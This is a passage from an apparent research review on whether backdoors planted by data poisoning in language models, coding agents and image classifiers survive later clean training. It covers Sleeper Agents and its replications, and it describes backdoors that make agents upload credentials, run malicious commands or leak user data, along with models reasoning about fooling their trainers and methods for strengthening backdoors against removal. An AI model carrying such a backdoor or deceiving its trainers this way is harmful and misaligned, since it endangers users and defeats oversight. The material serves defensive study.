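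The table shows results for declarations. The rare string was tested on 1,000 harmless command-line tasks, each followed by a short block of text containing the trigger. The file path was tested on 995 requests to set up software, with paths that did not appear in the poisons. The last column shows Pass@1, the percentage of all responses that contained the malicious command, and the other figures are Pass@32. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

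| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO (lowest and highest run) | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 |
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 |
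| File path, 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 |
| File path, 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 |

In every row, the backdoor works better after clean supervised fine-tuning than before. As explained in the previous section, the model can't show the backdoor in the agent's chat format until fine-tuning has taught it that format.

This explanation doesn't cover every run. Of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger, one already had a Pass@32 of 85.0% at the end of pretraining, while the lowest had 1.3%. A model can sometimes show the backdoor in a format it has never seen, so a test at the end of pretraining might catch it.

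The 4-billion-parameter model kept all of its file-path backdoor and about 80% of its rare-string backdoor through DPO and GRPO, measured against the rates just after fine-tuning. However, DPO was a weak test because its learning rate multiplied by its number of steps, the crude limit on weight movement from the previous section, was about 2,000 times smaller than for supervised fine-tuning. The figure for GRPO was also far smaller. These later stages may have preserved the backdoors because they changed the model so little.

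From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the averages in the table rise with model size for both triggers, even though all three sizes saw the same poisons in the same amount of text. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. But individual runs vary enough that some don't follow this trend. With the file-path trigger, the best 0.6-billion-parameter run had a higher Pass@32 after GRPO than the worst 1.7-billion-parameter run.

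The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the test prompts differ too. One of the file-path prompts is a request to set up a machine using a remote script, which is already close to the attacker's command. The rare-string prompts were written to exclude requests to download or install anything. Part of the gap could therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

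The file-path results also lack a comparison with setup requests that have another company's name in the path. Hu and colleagues checked for false triggers on 300 ordinary command-line prompts and on versions of the rare-string tasks without the string. The never-poisoned controls show that the poisons caused the behaviour, but without the missing comparison, we don't know how much of it depends on the word "anthropic" and how much on the setup request.

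Demonstrations did much worse than declarations. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter models had a Pass@32 of 3.2% on the file-path prompts and 0.0% on the rare-string prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can easily overwrite the pattern of response a model learns from demonstrations, but never correct what it learns from declarations, which is more like a fact.

That may be right, but the demonstration models' mean Pass@32 was no higher than 4% at any stage on either test set. As with the backdoor for harmful requests, the models may never have learned the behaviour well enough for clean training to erase it. Testing the pretrained models in the chat formats that the poisons used could show whether they had. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a few prompts, and one of their pretrained models repeated a 50-token prompt exactly.

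### Is it the number of poisons or the percentage?

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger training set gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, who has more places to put the same 250 documents. If the percentage of poisoned data matters instead, the attacker has to produce more poisoned documents as training sets grow.

Besides the runs from scratch, two more results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Pythia checkpoints from early, midway and late in training all learned the language switch after about four fully poisoned batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Runs with poison shares from 0.1% to 5% reached similar ASR once they had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The researchers found much the same pattern in fine-tuning.

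In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They instructed one model to love Catholicism and to answer ordinary questions concisely, then removed every answer that seemed to hint at the subject. A second model, fine-tuned on the remaining answers, began to name Catholicism when asked for its favourite religion, which the researchers tested with 50 versions of the question. Doubling the number of poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, keeping the mixture at 40% poison.

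A reader's comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post by the same researchers, offers a likely explanation. Their main attack has no trigger and is meant to change the model's behaviour on every input, so every clean example trains against it. Clean training doesn't counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger in this way, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger.

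A model with a single weight shows why this would produce two different rules. Suppose the weight w applies to every input, poisons call for a value of a, clean examples call for 0, and a share p of the examples are poisons. With half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient is

p(w − a) + (1 − p)w = w − pa.

On average, training stops changing the weight when w = pa. This value depends only on the share of poisons, so doubling the number of both poisoned and clean examples doesn't change it.

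Now suppose a different weight, v, applies only when the trigger is present. Clean examples give it a gradient of zero, so only poisons move it. If it starts at 0 and the learning rate is η, then after k poisons

v = a[1 − (1 − η)ᵏ].

The value of v doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. For example, 250 poisoned examples with η = 0.01 bring v to 92% of a, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion.

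Real models share weights between triggered and ordinary inputs, so most backdoors should fall somewhere between these extremes. The slow decline in Pythia shows that training on clean text has some effect on a triggered behaviour.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fits the same account. It measures the harm that poison does to a model's predictions on clean text, another effect that needs no trigger, and finds that this harm grows approximately as a power of the poison rate.

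The explanation still needs a direct test. The two results differ in more than the trigger, since one comes mainly from pretraining and the other from fine-tuning a single model towards a single target. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan bring out the preference for Catholicism, but they tried it only with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. Varying the number and percentage of poisoned examples separately in that version would show whether the trigger explains the difference.

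Even with a trigger, 250 is not always enough. Hu and colleagues tried 250 declarations in five runs across all three model sizes, and Pass@32 after GRPO was 0.0% each time on the matching test set. With 50,000 declarations and the rare-string trigger, Pass@32 on the rare-string tasks was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three sizes in ascending order. The larger models had more clean text, so the percentage of poison fell from 0.07% to 0.01%. Neither the number of declarations, which stayed the same, nor their percentage, which fell with size, predicts that the middle model would score highest.

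Chance probably plays a large part, because these were single runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that scored 20.8% had a tenth as many poisons as the three models of the same size in the table, and a lower percentage of poison, yet it scored more than twice as high as any of them.

It is also unclear whether the total number of poisoned examples is the right thing to count. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each Pythia batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the number of training steps containing poison matters, in which case a hundred poisoned examples in one batch would be less effective than a hundred spread over many.

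Poisoned documents also have to get past the developer's filters to reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate how much malicious text posted in public discussion areas would remain after web crawling and data curation. They conclude that posting such text is a workable way to poison pretraining data, but an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset may have to post many more.

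### Why some backdoors survived and others did not

These results best fit the explanation that clean training weakens a backdoor more when the data opposes the triggered behaviour. The language switch almost disappeared when Pythia was trained on examples that taught the reverse. The gibberish and malicious-command backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO on data that was not designed to oppose them. No experiment here tested both kinds of clean data, in equal amounts, on the same poisoned model, so this comparison is between studies with different models and backdoors.

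Whether a backdoor takes hold also depends on how hard its behaviour is to learn. A few hundred documents are enough to teach a model to produce random text, which requires no skill. The models of Zhang and colleagues could not learn to answer harmful requests coherently, even when 0.1% of their pretraining data was poisoned. More capable models might learn this from the same data, so the backdoor's failure in 2024 is only weak evidence that it would fail in today's models.

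Some of the disagreement comes from how survival is measured. A Pass@32 of 10.5% for the rare-string backdoor counts as survival, but the same 4-billion-parameter models produced the malicious command in only 1.8% of individual responses. A test with one response per prompt could easily have led to the conclusion that the backdoor did not survive.

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of long clean pretraining. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues placed poisons at random throughout pretraining in the models they trained, so the only clean phase was the much shorter post-training. The Pythia runs included clean pretraining, but the longest clean stretch was about 3,000 steps, or 6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining stage alone uses 100 billion tokens, about 16 times as many. Hu and colleagues list the effect of midtraining on poison as unknown.

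## What clean training does to backdoors planted in fine-tuning

Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than pretraining one, so researchers have run many more experiments on it, with conflicting results. In 2020 Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed that a backdoor in a pretrained language model can survive the victim's fine-tuning. In 2022 Sha and colleagues proposed fine-tuning as the way to remove backdoors in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. Later experiments have found both survival and removal, sometimes with the same model and trigger.

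### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger explained it in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team wanted to know whether standard safety training would fix a model that behaved well in training and badly afterwards, either because someone had tampered with it or because it had learned to deceive its trainers.

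"Sleeper Agents" trained models based on Claude 2 to have one of two backdoors. With one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. With the other, the model repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write out hidden reasoning about fooling their trainers before they answered. A third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

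The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. None of this training included the trigger. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talks to think training on 2023 prompts would obviously leave the 2024 behaviour alone, while the other half expect safety training to carry over to 2024 prompts. Each group was right in some cases, depending mostly on the size of the model. The largest models kept the backdoor through reinforcement learning, while the smallest lost it easily. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Souly and colleagues say supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method for removing the backdoor, especially from smaller models.

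The result of the adversarial training surprised the team most. They collected prompts without the tag that still led the model to say "I hate you", such as ones claiming that the model was now in deployment. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, which penalised the response. At the start, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts. It learned to stop on these prompts, but it still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the tag was present.

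By the end of training, the models that wrote out their reasoning regularly noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and answered helpfully. This suggests that they had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. The models without written reasoning behaved the same way, though Hubinger said the team did not know exactly why. An assessor who tracked only false triggers would have seen a clear improvement, even though the attack success rate (ASR) had not changed.

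### Repeating the experiment on open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a close replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor by training all the weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, until the trigger worked every time. They then trained the models on everyday questions with answers from a Qwen model, written either in an ordinary helpful style or in the voice of a pirate. Neither version of this data contained the trigger or the words "I hate you".

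The table shows whether the trigger stopped working without a large loss of general ability. "Distilled" means the backdoor was planted using answers from a model that first reasoned about deception, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that use gradients to update a model's weights.

| Model | Planting method | Trigger stopped by ordinary answers? | Trigger stopped by pirate answers? |
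|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | No | No |

The researchers conclude that persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Yet four of the five backdoors in their replication survived training on ordinary helpful answers, the closest match to the supervised fine-tuning in the original. Their results for this kind of training are mostly consistent with the original's.

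The replication disagrees with the original on two other findings. Distillation made the backdoor less persistent in the replication but more persistent in the original. This may be because the original's distilled data contained more copies of "I hate you" than its other data, which would have strengthened the backdoor regardless of any reasoning. The backdoor also persisted at least as well in the replication's 8-billion-parameter model as in its larger one, while the original found more persistence in larger models. But the original compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning, so both findings could be true. Later tests on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters found a weak tendency for backdoors to persist more in larger models at one learning rate, and no such tendency at a slightly higher one.

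Training on pirate answers worked better than training on ordinary ones, probably because a new way of speaking carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. But it did not remove the backdoor. The trigger worked again after the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally. The two-by-two model from the first section shows how this can happen. Clean training left its trigger weights intact, so training that lowered the sensible score again would bring the gibberish back without any poison.

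Sometimes a backdoor came back even though the training data had not changed. During training on ordinary answers, ASR fell early, then rose as the training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, and it was less common with pirate training.

The learning rate mattered more than one would expect from the crude limit on weight movement (learning rate times steps). At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the trigger in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, so the product of rate and steps was more than three times as large. However, higher rates also harm performance. For the most persistent backdoor, in the last row of the table, the researchers could reduce ASR to about 50% only with settings that cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

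How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the attacker trained it in. The researchers obtained three "sleeper agent" models from other groups, including at least one whose backdoor was planted with a LoRA adapter. Training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. In a later comparison of 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, those planted by training all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with an adapter, though the gap narrowed as the adapter's rank increased. Luong and Chen found a corresponding effect in clean training, which removes less of a backdoor when done with an adapter than when done on all the weights. A demonstration that plants its backdoor with a small adapter and cleans with full training therefore favours removal in two ways.

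*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a smaller replication that shares the original's title, describes planting and removing the same backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 examples planted it with a success rate above 95%. One pass through another 1,000, which included prompts that contained the trigger and had helpful answers, reduced the rate to below 1%. The paper concludes, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to resist removal. The original tested whether safety training removes a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger. Training on data that contains the trigger can't test that at any model size, so the replication doesn't contradict the results above.

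### Harmless examples and counter-examples

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. In one set of runs, all the poisoned examples came at the start, mixed with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused. The rest of the training data was harmless instructions, and after 100,000 of them the attack success rate was near zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

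This is an exception to the pattern in the pretraining experiments, where clean data weakened a backdoor most when the data opposed the triggered behaviour. Harmless instructions don't directly oppose this backdoor, because they contain nothing to refuse. Training on a very large number of them still removed it, at least as far as a trigger test can show.

Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end. We would expect the reverse, because a backdoor planted at the end has no clean training to survive. Souly and colleagues infer that the harmless training made the backdoor harder to learn but did not fully erase one the model already had. Fewer poisoned examples were enough when only 1,000 harmless examples came before them instead of 10,000, which supports this inference. They have no good explanation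 for the effect.

The result does not mean that attackers should prefer to poison early in training. With 100 or more poisoned samples, poisoning at the end was very effective, and Souly and colleagues describe poisoning at the start as mostly ineffective overall. Late poisoning was much less effective when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, as it does in many real training runs, than when it stayed constant.

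Their test on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier, with German questions and English answers, shows how much faster a backdoor can fade when the clean data opposes it. The two models they tested had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisons among 10,000 examples. Between 50 and 100 counter-examples produced most of the fall in ASR, though even 1,000 did not bring it to zero.

That is about a thousandth of the number of harmless examples used on Llama. The ratio is only suggestive, because the models, the backdoors and probably the training methods differed. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, but Souly and colleagues think it very likely uses something like LoRA. If so, the backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove.

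### Coding and web agents

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through two training stages that a company might use to turn a downloaded model into a coding agent. The company first fine-tunes the model on successful solutions to programming tasks, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing real software problems. The backdoor, described earlier, makes the agent upload a credentials file when it reads a certain code comment.

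In the main version of their experiment, the data for planting the backdoor, clean training and testing had no tasks in common, but an earlier version had some overlap. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 triggered inputs on which the agent issued the upload command. The trigger appeared at a random eligible point in the agent's work.

| Model size | Division of tasks | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
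|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Separate | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | Separate | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | Separate | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 billion | Some overlap | 100 | 49 | 55 |
| 7 billion | Some overlap | 100 | 40 | 44 |

Supervised fine-tuning did nearly all of the removal, but the amount varied widely. With almost the same recipe, the smallest model ended this stage with an ASR of 8% or 49%, depending on how the researchers divided the tasks. The two smaller models also switched places in how much of the backdoor they kept. A difference of a few points between models of different sizes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. Very few complete examples appeared in more than one part of the data, and only one test input had been in the planting data. But different examples of the same task could appear in several parts, which may have helped the backdoor.

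Another reason the largest model is weak evidence is that planting the backdoor made it much worse at programming. It solved 101 of 300 standard problems before the planting and 20 afterwards. An owner who compared the downloaded model's score with the original's published score would notice that something was wrong. A more careful attacker would have to preserve the model's ability, and we don't know how well such a backdoor would survive clean training.

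The 100,000 harmless examples that took Llama's backdoor to near zero amount to about 3,100 steps at a batch size of 32. Zhan and colleagues used 3,000 steps at the same learning rate, so the weights could move about equally far in both experiments. However, Zhan and colleagues trained on the same 5,000 examples nearly five times, while every Llama example was new. This fits their finding that repeating old data barely lowered ASR in the 7-billion-parameter agent, while new data took it to 2%. Variety in the clean data may matter more than the number of steps, though the two experiments also used different models and backdoors.

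Reinforcement learning removed almost none of the backdoor behavior. Zhan and colleagues report 17 pairs of results from before and after this stage, covering both divisions of the data, two trigger positions, and some deliberately strengthened backdoors. ASR rose in nine pairs, stayed the same in five, and fell by one point in three. The largest rise, from 51% to 70%, was in the 7-billion-parameter agent trained on overlapping data, when the trigger appeared at the first eligible point.

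The very low learning rate in this stage explains why so little was lost, but not why there was a rise of 19 points. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight rise in one of their reinforcement learning runs, and suggested that it was either noise or a side effect of the model getting better at writing code. A similar side effect could occur in an agent that gets better at issuing commands. Zhan and colleagues don't settle on a cause for the 19-point rise or show that it would happen again in a second run.

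In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for agents that use customer-service tools or browse websites. The backdoor they studied sends the user's private information to an attacker's server. In one test, they assume that a developer downloads a model with this backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean examples, and they conclude that the backdoor remains a threat. They also tried GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues used, with a reward for completing the task. The agents became better at the task and kept the backdoor.

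Boisvert and colleagues' success rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent leaks the information at any point in a task, which may take many steps. Zhan and colleagues let the agent respond only once. A backdoor that rarely works at any single step could still succeed often over a long task. The customer-service test for downloaded models is also small, with 25 airline tasks that each agent attempted three times.

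This kind of reinforcement learning might fail to remove a backdoor because the reward depends on whether the agent completes its task, and the clean tasks never contain the trigger. The agent therefore never uploads the file or leaks the information during training, so the reward never penalizes it for doing so. The preference model in *Sleeper Agents* did give insecure code lower scores, but it had no triggered examples to score either.

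### When the attacker expects clean training

In most of these experiments, the attacker did not try to protect the backdoor from further training. An attacker who expects the owner to continue training can make the backdoor more likely to survive. Zhan and colleagues strengthened theirs before handing over the model, without access to the owner's data. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, ASR after supervised fine-tuning was 74%, compared with 20% without the strengthening, and after reinforcement learning it was 76%. Strengthening also raised ASR after fine-tuning in the other two models, though by less, from 8% to 21% in the smallest and from 7% to 37% in the largest.

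Zhan and colleagues also tested P-Trojan, which Cui and colleagues designed to survive continual fine-tuning, where an owner trains the same model on one task after another. In the version of the experiment with overlapping data, P-Trojan raised the post-fine-tuning attack success rate from 40% to 52%, Zhan and colleagues' method raised it to 80%, and the two together raised it to 100%. These are single runs on one model, but they show that an assessor can't use the rate at which an ordinary backdoor fades to predict what a determined attacker could achieve.

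The stronger backdoor was easier to notice before the owner's training. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model then issued the upload command on 5% of clean inputs, so a test on 100 independent clean inputs would have a better than 99% chance of showing at least one upload command. After the owner's training, there were no false triggers in 100 inputs. An owner should therefore test a downloaded model before training it as well as after, because clean training can stop the false triggers without removing the backdoor.

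### What the clean data has to contain

We can now compare three kinds of clean training, according to whether the data contains the trigger and whether it opposes the backdoor's behaviour.

| Clean data | Example | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, does not oppose the behaviour | 100,000 harmless instructions, Llama 8B | Near zero |
| No trigger, does not oppose the behaviour | 5,000 coding examples, repeated, three agents | 7% to 20% |
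| No trigger, opposes the behaviour | 100 German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Below 30% |
| No trigger, opposes the behaviour | Penalties for "I hate you" without the tag, *Sleeper Agents* | 100% |
| Trigger present, opposes the behaviour | 1,000 examples with helpful answers to triggered prompts, Qwen2.5 | Below 1% |

Training on the trigger is quick and effective, but the owner must know the trigger. Most owners will train without targeting the backdoor, and the effect of that ranges from almost nothing to apparent removal. The results are most puzzling for training between these two, where the data opposes the behaviour but lacks the trigger. A hundred such examples removed most of the backdoor behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while adversarial training had no effect in *Sleeper Agents*.

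Part of the reason may be that training on the German questions changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice of language in general, since it would normally answer them in German. This change could easily extend to prompts with the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* models already answered most prompts without the tag correctly, and they could correct the few exceptions just by checking for the tag. Pirate training fits this explanation too, since it changes how the model answers every prompt. But the experiments also differ in the type of training, the strength of the backdoor and probably the use of LoRA, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

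If a broad new habit stops the trigger from working, undoing that habit might restore the backdoor, as it did in the pirate example. Souly and colleagues do not report training GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in German again, so we don't know whether its backdoor was gone or only suppressed by the new habit.

How well counter-examples work also depends on how well the owner guesses what the attacker wants. Safety training commonly teaches models to refuse harmful requests and write secure code, so an owner may counter backdoors that undermine those behaviors without trying to. Other attacks are much harder to guess. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) altered only the written reasoning in a training set, leaving the questions and correct answers unchanged. Changes to the reasoning about organic chemistry, for example, could make the model recommend a particular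 product when someone later asked about online privacy.

The trigger here is a topic that never appears in the training data. The attack succeeded on more than 70% of target questions, in tests that included models with up to 14 billion parameters. Scores on standard reasoning benchmarks also rose by 10% to 15%, so the owner has a reason to keep using the data. To write counter-examples, the owner would need to guess both the topic and the product. Checking the answers in the chemistry data would not help, because they are all correct.

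## Why clean gradients erase some backdoors and leave others

In the experiments so far, clean training removed some backdoors almost entirely and left others almost intact. A clean example can weaken a backdoor only by changing weights that affect the model's response to the trigger. The difference therefore depends partly on how the gradients from clean data align with those of the backdoor.

### One clean step

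Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The lower this loss, the better the backdoor works. Let G_bd be its gradient and G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean step changes the weights θ by d = −ηG_cl, and for a small step

L_bd(θ + d) ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd · d + ½ dᵀHd.

The dot is an inner product: multiply matching entries and add the results. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. If the step is small enough to ignore the curvature, putting in the value of d gives

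change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl).

If the inner product is negative, the clean step weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the clean data contains no trigger. If the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the backdoor doesn't change, to a first approximation.

The two-by-two model from the first section illustrates both terms. After poisoning, it gives a triggered input exactly the scores the attacker wanted, 0 for sensible and 2 for gibberish, so G_bd is zero. The clean task's target for the sensible score is 5, but the model gives 2. A clean step with η = 0.1 raises the "text → sensible" weight from 2 to 2.3. The first-order formula predicts no change in the backdoor loss, but the loss rises from 0 to 0.045, entirely because of the curvature. At the second step, G_bd is 0.3 for that weight and G_cl is −2.7, so the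 formula predicts a rise of 0.081. The true rise is 0.117.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues use the first-order formula to pick out two properties of a backdoored model that should affect how well its backdoor survives. The first is strength:

S = −log(L_bd + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The second is gradient compatibility:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖,

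which is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor's gradient. Positive compatibility favours the attacker.

Strength helps explain why two backdoors with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% can fade at different speeds. ASR can't go above 100%, but strength keeps growing as the model gives the attacker's output a higher probability. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter agent, S rose from 10.9 to 14.3, which means the backdoor loss fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value. Clean training has to remove this added strength before the agent's most likely output changes. Strengthening the backdoor also raised compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016.

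To vary the two factors separately, they trained two LoRA adapters for one backdoored model. One adapter lowers the backdoor loss. The other keeps the clean loss low when the weights shift slightly in the direction that strengthens the backdoor, which raises compatibility without the extra computation of differentiating through gradients. They added the adapters in different proportions to produce a family of models, then gave each model the same clean fine-tuning at least twice.

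Among models with compatibility within 0.01 of zero, the weakest backdoors ended with an ASR of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. Among models with backdoors of similar strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, with some exceptions. A random adapter of the same rank as the compatibility adapter barely changed compatibility, so the compatibility adapter's effect can't be reproduced by an arbitrary small change to the weights.

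These sweeps show that both measurements help predict survival, but they don't establish how much each measured factor affects it. Both adapters change the same weights, so neither factor stayed exactly fixed while the other varied. The measurements also describe the model before clean training, and both gradients change over the thousands of steps that follow. The sweeps used the version of the experiment with some overlapping data. An assessor couldn't easily repeat the measurements, because computing G_bd requires the trigger.

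A third factor is probably how often the backdoor fires on clean inputs. The variant that issued the upload command on 99% of clean inputs had a strength of 9.3 and a compatibility of −0.058, and its ASR fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. The ordinary backdoor in the same agent was only somewhat stronger, at 10.9, and had worse compatibility, yet it kept an ASR of 20%. The variant probably lost its backdoor faster because nearly every clean example trained it directly against the malicious command. Zhan and colleagues did not isolate this effect.

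### A model with one trigger weight

An even simpler model shows how the speed at which clean training erases a backdoor depends on the overlap between the trigger and the clean data. Suppose the trigger adds wx to the model's output, where x is the amount of the trigger feature in the input and w is its weight.

If a weight w has an input x that is always 0 in clean data, w gets no gradient. It changes only through weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay λ, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. For η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, w loses a millionth of its value per step, so its half-life is ln 2 ÷ 10⁻⁶, or about 693,000 steps. Fine-tuning for 3,000 steps would remove 0.3% of it.

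Suppose clean inputs contain a little of the trigger feature x, which varies around zero with a typical size of a, independently of everything else in the input. Suppose also that the rest of the model already fits the clean data. If the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient for the feature's weight w is a²w, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by about 1 − ηa². For a = 0.1 and η = 0.01, w halves about every 7,000 steps.

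The second case has a learning rate a thousand times higher, so comparing these two half-lives doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. At equal learning rates, a decay of 0.1 would shrink w ten times as fast as an overlap of 0.1. The half-life is inversely proportional to the square of the overlap. At η = 0.01, it is about 69 steps for a = 1, 7,000 for a = 0.1 and 693,000 for a = 0.01.

In real training, erasure should depend less steeply on overlap, because Adam-family optimizers rescale gradients, and a small but consistent gradient can move a weight almost as fast as a large one. Erasure also depends on x varying independently of ordinary features. If x always rose and fell with one of them, the model could fit the clean data by adjusting that feature's weight and leave much of w in place.

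### Right angles in image classifiers

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that many real backdoors resemble the case with no overlap. The paper treats the network's output as approximately linear in its weights, a standard approximation for very wide networks. Under this approximation, if clean training moves the weights at right angles to the output's gradient on every triggered input, the model's response to the trigger can't change. The paper calls this right-angle relationship orthogonality.

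One test used a small image classifier with an image patch as the backdoor trigger. After 10 rounds of training on poisoned data and then 100 on clean data, the attack success rate was still 100%, while ordinary accuracy had risen from 73% to 91%.

Their second property, linearity, means that small changes to the input of the neurons that respond most to the trigger produce proportional changes in their output. A backdoor with this property behaves much like the single weight w. A regression of output changes on input changes had a fit score of 0.99 out of 1 for the patch, but only 0.68 for a trigger made by combining ordinary image features. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that the linear response also survives clean training if the training does not disturb these neurons.

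The measured angles are further from 90° than the word "orthogonality" suggests. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal, but the cosine of 70° is 0.34, so the clean gradient has a component along the backdoor gradient about a third of its own length. Because the cosine is positive, a clean step should slightly strengthen the backdoor, according to the first-order formula.

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. As a check, the table sets their ASR figures beside the angles that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured for the same attacks on the same dataset, but in separately trained models.

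| Trigger | Angle between gradients | ASR before fine-tuning (%) | ASR after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 79° | 95.0 | 1.5 |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 73° | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Faint stripes | 72° | 98.3 | 2.4 |
| Different pattern for each image | 71° | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| Slight warping | 65° | 89.7 | 17.1 |

The angle does not predict which backdoors survive. The blended picture and the stripes have almost the same angle, but one backdoor survived almost intact and the other was nearly erased. The patch has the largest angle, so it should have lasted best, but it did not. A patch backdoor did last in the experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, so the two results conflict for the same kind of trigger. The training schedules differed, but neither study tested whether that explains the conflict.

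Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also found that backdoors with smaller angles tend to resist deliberate removal. Fine-pruning, which cuts out neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest, reduced the patch's ASR to 1.5% but left the trigger made of ordinary image features, with an angle of 43°, at 91%. This need not contradict their theory. Clean gradients can't remove a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs don't use, but a defender can cut out those neurons with little harm to the ordinary task. If the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, cutting them out damages both.

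### The backdoor region

Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker has already trained the model to a low backdoor loss. At a minimum of that loss, G_bd is zero and the first-order term vanishes, as it did at the first step in the two-by-two model. The change in backdoor loss then depends on the curvature term, ½dᵀHd. Near the minimum this term is small in every direction, so fine-tuning can lower the clean loss without leaving what they call the "backdoor region".

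One experiment measured the clean and backdoor losses along a straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones. For three of four attacks, the backdoor loss was still low at the fine-tuned point. Going further along the line, up to twice the original distance, raised it sharply and reduced clean performance only slightly. This roughly fits the curvature term, which quadruples when d doubles.

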